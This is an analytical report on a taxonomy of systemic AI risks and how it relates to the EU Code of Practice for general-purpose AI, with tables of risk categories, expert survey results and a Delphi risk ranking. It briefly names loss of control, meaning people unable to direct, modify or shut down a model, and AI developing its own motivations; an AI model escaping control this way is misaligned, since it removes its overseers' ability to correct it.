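Some labels do not match their descriptions. "Limitations in model generative accuracy" sounds like it refers to model errors, but its description is about convincing deepfakes, which are dangerous because the model makes them so well. A company that relied on the label might try to make its output more realistic and so increase the risk. "Evolutionary dynamics" sounds like a process of variation and selection, but its description is only that AI may develop its own motivations and behave unpredictably.

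The executive summary also lists "cumulative effects of AI practices" as a source, but the table of 50 sources omits it. The omission matters because accumulation is central to the paper's account of systemic risk. The nearest entry mentions harm that appears subtly or over the long term, which is about timing and visibility rather than accumulation. A single event can cause harm that takes years to appear, and many small harms can add up quickly.

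Uuk and colleagues also warn that the categories and descriptions in this first version may change. That fairly answers criticism of the repeats and the misleading labels, which an editor could correct without rereading the literature. Connecting the sources to the categories would take much more work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* shows one way to do it. Its database classifies more than 1,700 risks under two taxonomies, one for how, when and why a risk arises and another for its subject area, so a user can look up both for a given risk. Uuk and colleagues suggest integrating their work with that database.

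## Did the taxonomy shape the Code of Practice, and how have researchers received it?

The drafters of the Code of Practice had their own taxonomy before Uuk and colleagues published theirs. It was in the Code's first draft, released on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Uuk and colleagues' paper is dated 22 November and appeared on arXiv in December. Its main text does not discuss the draft. The paper describes the official taxonomy as still planned and presents its research as a contribution to it, but this does not show that the drafters used the research.

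Uuk and his coauthors could have shared early results with the Code's drafters. The drafters worked partly from a public consultation that drew more than 400 contributions by 18 September, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting, more than two thirds of them academics or individual experts. With so many researchers taking part, an idea that appears in both a paper and the Code is weak evidence that the paper influenced the Code. The final text on safety and security, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, cites the AI Act and "international approaches" as the basis for its risk list, but no academic research.

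The structure of the Code's taxonomy comes from the law. The first draft divided it into types, nature and sources of risk. Article 56 of the Act names all three, and CSIS noted that they were already implicit in Recital 110. Uuk and colleagues cover types and sources but do not separately describe the nature of the risks.

The taxonomy and the Code have one documented personal link, through a different paper. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts how to reduce such risks. Their coauthor Rishi Bommasani, of Stanford University, also had a role in the Code. According to a footnote, that role was "entirely unrelated" to the study. The study and the Code's first draft bear the same date, so neither team could have copied the other's published text. Both include whistleblower protections, risk committees and outside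 assessment of models, so people who read the same literature can evidently arrive at similar lists on their own.

### From six risks to four

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk: CBRN risks, cyber offence, loss of control, automated use of AI in research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets and took part in the drafting, discusses each type in *EU AI Act* (2024).

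In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, the drafters assumed that only a small number of models would fall into the top tier. They warned that the Code might need significant changes if that number grew considerably. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, the chairs asked for written comments by the end of the month.

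The final text of 10 July 2025 has four "specified systemic risks":

- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

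The other two risks from the first draft are still in the Code, but in less prominent places. The list of sources of risk now includes discriminatory bias and the ability to automate AI research, and non-discrimination is one of the examples under the broader types of risk. Hugging Face had objected that automated research was at best a risk factor, and the final text treats it as one. This is better evidence of influence than any match with the taxonomy, because Hugging Face sent its comments to the drafters, though others may well have made the same point.

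### The 13 categories and the final Code

Companies that sign the Code must always count the four specified risks as systemic. They must also list other possible risks from five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then examine the nature and sources of each listed risk and decide which ones are systemic. The appendix gives examples that companies "will draw upon" for this.

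The table compares these lists with the 13 categories. Neither document makes the matches.

| Category in the taxonomy | Closest specified risk | Closest entry in Appendix 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Loss of control | Safety |
| Democracy | Harmful manipulation, in part | Democratic processes |
| Discrimination | None | Non-discrimination |
| Economy | None | Economic security |
| Environment | None | The environment |
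| Fundamental rights | Harmful manipulation, in part | Fundamental rights, including privacy |
| Governance | None | None |
| Harms to non-humans | None | Non-human welfare |
| Information | Harmful manipulation | False content |
| Irreversible change | None | None |
| Power | None | Concentration of power |
| Security | Cyber offence | Public security, critical infrastructure |
| Warfare | CBRN | Public security |

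Seven of the taxonomy's 13 categories have no counterpart among the Code's four specified risks, but only two of them, Governance and Irreversible change, are also missing from Appendix 1.1. The Code mentions irreversibility elsewhere as a characteristic that can make a risk systemic, which makes more sense than treating it as a separate category.

The best evidence that the taxonomy influenced the Code is that both cover the environment, concentration of power and non-human welfare. All three are in the Code's Appendix 1.1 but not among the examples in Recital 110, so the drafters must have found them elsewhere. The environment is easy to explain because environmental protection is among the aims in Article 1 of the Act. Concentration of power was already a common concern, and Uuk and colleagues cite an earlier list that includes it. Non-human welfare is the most suggestive match because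 it is rare in AI policy, but anyone in the consultation could have proposed it.

The Code's list of risk sources is evidence against the taxonomy's influence. The list includes sources from Recital 110 that the taxonomy's table lacks, such as release strategies and access to tools, and omits development races and winner-take-all dynamics, which are in the table. The drafters seem to have followed the recital and added more technical detail.

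### The dispute over the short list

Philipp Hacker, Lilian Edwards and Atoosa Kasirzadeh write in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that some participants in the negotiations wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society or human survival. Others wanted equal attention to risks such as violations of fundamental rights, which may be more likely to occur now and to affect many vulnerable people. The broader approach would have created more uncertainty for companies and made their costs harder to calculate. Hacker and colleagues call the result a compromise, but say it has a "fundamental rights gap" because they doubt that companies will give much attention to risks outside the four.

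Hugging Face had already criticised the six risks in the first draft as too narrow and too speculative. It thought the main danger was accidental harm from companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale. For example, AI-written code might cause a global computer outage, or a model might wrongly summarise people's histories for a benefits office. It suspected that the drafters had chosen risks that large developers already covered in their own safety policies. It argued that small developers would struggle to find shared, well-tested ways to reduce risks that scientists did not yet agree on.

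Hugging Face has an interest here, since many small developers use its platform. Its view that CBRN risks were "remote" applied to the models of late 2024, which were much less capable than today's. But its point about accidents doesn't depend on that view, and none of the four specified risks clearly covers a blackout caused by an ordinary mistake.

There is also a legal argument for a short list, which turns on what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings:

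- **The kind of risk must be unique to the most advanced models.** This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.** CBRN risks would qualify if these models gave attackers much more help than older ones.
- **The risk must come from capabilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share them.** Ordinary text generation would count, and so would most of the harms it can cause.

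Hacker and colleagues would prefer the last reading but conclude that the law supports the one based on the level of risk. Discrimination is a difficult case on that reading. Some research finds that larger models can show less explicit bias after suitable training, while other studies find that implicit bias increases with size. They still count large-scale discrimination as systemic, partly because people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. This argument is not entirely convincing, because the test concerns a model's capabilities rather than how widely it is used. False output is even harder to include, since error rates tend to fall as models improve. One study they cite found rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4.

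The dispute has had practical consequences since these duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026. A signatory that assesses only the four specified risks has not followed the Code, and even full adherence does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. But the AI Office can easily spot a missing assessment of cyber offence, whereas if a company has considered discrimination and decided that it is not a systemic risk of its model, the Office has to show that the company judged wrongly.

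### Critics of the legal concept

Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition without criticising it. Theodoros Karathanasis, a legal researcher, argues that it is ambiguous, according to a summary in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI models*. The definition uses both "high-impact" and "significant impact", which could confuse the source of a risk with the size of its effect on the EU market. Karathanasis asks whether companies will exploit this ambiguity, for example by admitting that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic. The version of the Code's taxonomy he examined still included discrimination.

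In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), Samuel Carey of Stockholm University goes further, arguing that the Act writes uncertainty into law because legislators used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what these models might do. As a result, companies get to decide much of what the term covers. Carey also sees a gap in the distinction between models and systems. The Act recognises systemic risk in the model, but much of the harm occurs in products built on it, and these may escape serious oversight unless they fall into one of the Act's high-risk classes.

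The complaint about delegation applies more to the broader risk types in Appendix 1.1, where companies judge for themselves which risks are systemic, than to the four specified risks, which signatories cannot leave out. Moving discrimination onto the mandatory list would therefore reduce uncertainty as well as protect fundamental rights, as long as the drafters could say clearly what companies had to test.

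Hacker and colleagues object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They point out that image models far from the frontier cause serious harm by creating fake nude pictures of real people. They would separate the definition of systemic risk from the question of which companies have to deal with it, which the Act combines. Lawmakers could still limit the duties to large companies or highly capable models, for instance to spare small firms, without implying that other models are safe. They would also drop the condition about the EU market.

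This proposal would suit the taxonomy well because the taxonomy's categories already cover all kinds of AI. Kasirzadeh coauthored both papers, so the second is partly her own criticism of the definition used in the first.

### How researchers cite the taxonomy

Carey cites the taxonomy in passing, as do Hacker and colleagues, and both make mistakes. The taxonomy's 13 categories are kinds of risk, and its 50 sources are causes and contributing factors, but Carey describes the categories as "potential causes" of systemic risk and the sources as "supporting factors". Carey's broader point, that the risks from AI are more diffuse than those in finance, still holds despite this error.

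Hacker and colleagues cite the taxonomy, with one other work, for "documented instances" of severe harm from conventional models. The taxonomy is a purely descriptive review, so it cannot support that claim. Their argument doesn't need the citation, because they also cite separate research on fake nude images. The reference also gives four of Kasirzadeh's coauthors the wrong first names.

Neither passage discusses how Uuk and colleagues derived their categories or whether the categories overlap. Such citations show that researchers find the paper useful as a reference for the range of possible harms, but they are not an independent check on the list.

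### Which measures might work?

The taxonomy contains no advice on how to reduce the risks it lists. The survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues addresses that question for only four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. The team took these from the Act rather than the taxonomy's 13 categories.

They collected possible measures from the literature and refined the list at a workshop in June 2024. They then asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each risk. The experts worked on AI safety or on one of the four risk areas. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, and they chose the combination of up to ten measures they preferred. Three measures did best overall:

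| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits of models before release | 62–87% |

These percentages are shares of experts, so they do not measure how much a measure would reduce a risk. Experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it, and many measures look good under those conditions. Only 7.9% of the experts, about six people, came from industry, so the finding that at least 91% considered every measure feasible is weak evidence of what developers think.

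### Which risks come first?

Uuk and colleagues did not rank their categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has since ranked a different list, the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Peter Slattery, the repository's lead author, coauthored both the Uuk taxonomy and the ranking.

They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion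 in losses.

If governments and companies added no new AI-specific safeguards, these five risks had the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

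The severity scores of the top five risks are too close for their order to mean much. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of 10% or more. When they assumed practical and cost-effective safeguards, five risks still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts. Specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do, and those who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The definition of catastrophe also makes some risks hard to compare, since an economic risk could meet it by causing $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

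The results partly support both sides of the dispute over the Code. Weapons and cyberattacks rank near the top, and the Code's specified risks cover them. But the environment, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power also remain above 10% with safeguards, and none is a specified risk. That is a good reason for companies to examine them seriously under Appendix 1.1. It doesn't settle whether they are systemic in the Act's sense, because the experts rated how bad the harm could be, not whether it depends on the most advanced models.

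The ranking also cannot be applied directly to the taxonomy. Competitive dynamics is a risk in the Delphi study, but Uuk and colleagues list development races as a source of risk. The category "harms to non-humans" has no usable score because the severity scale did not directly cover harm to animals or AI systems.
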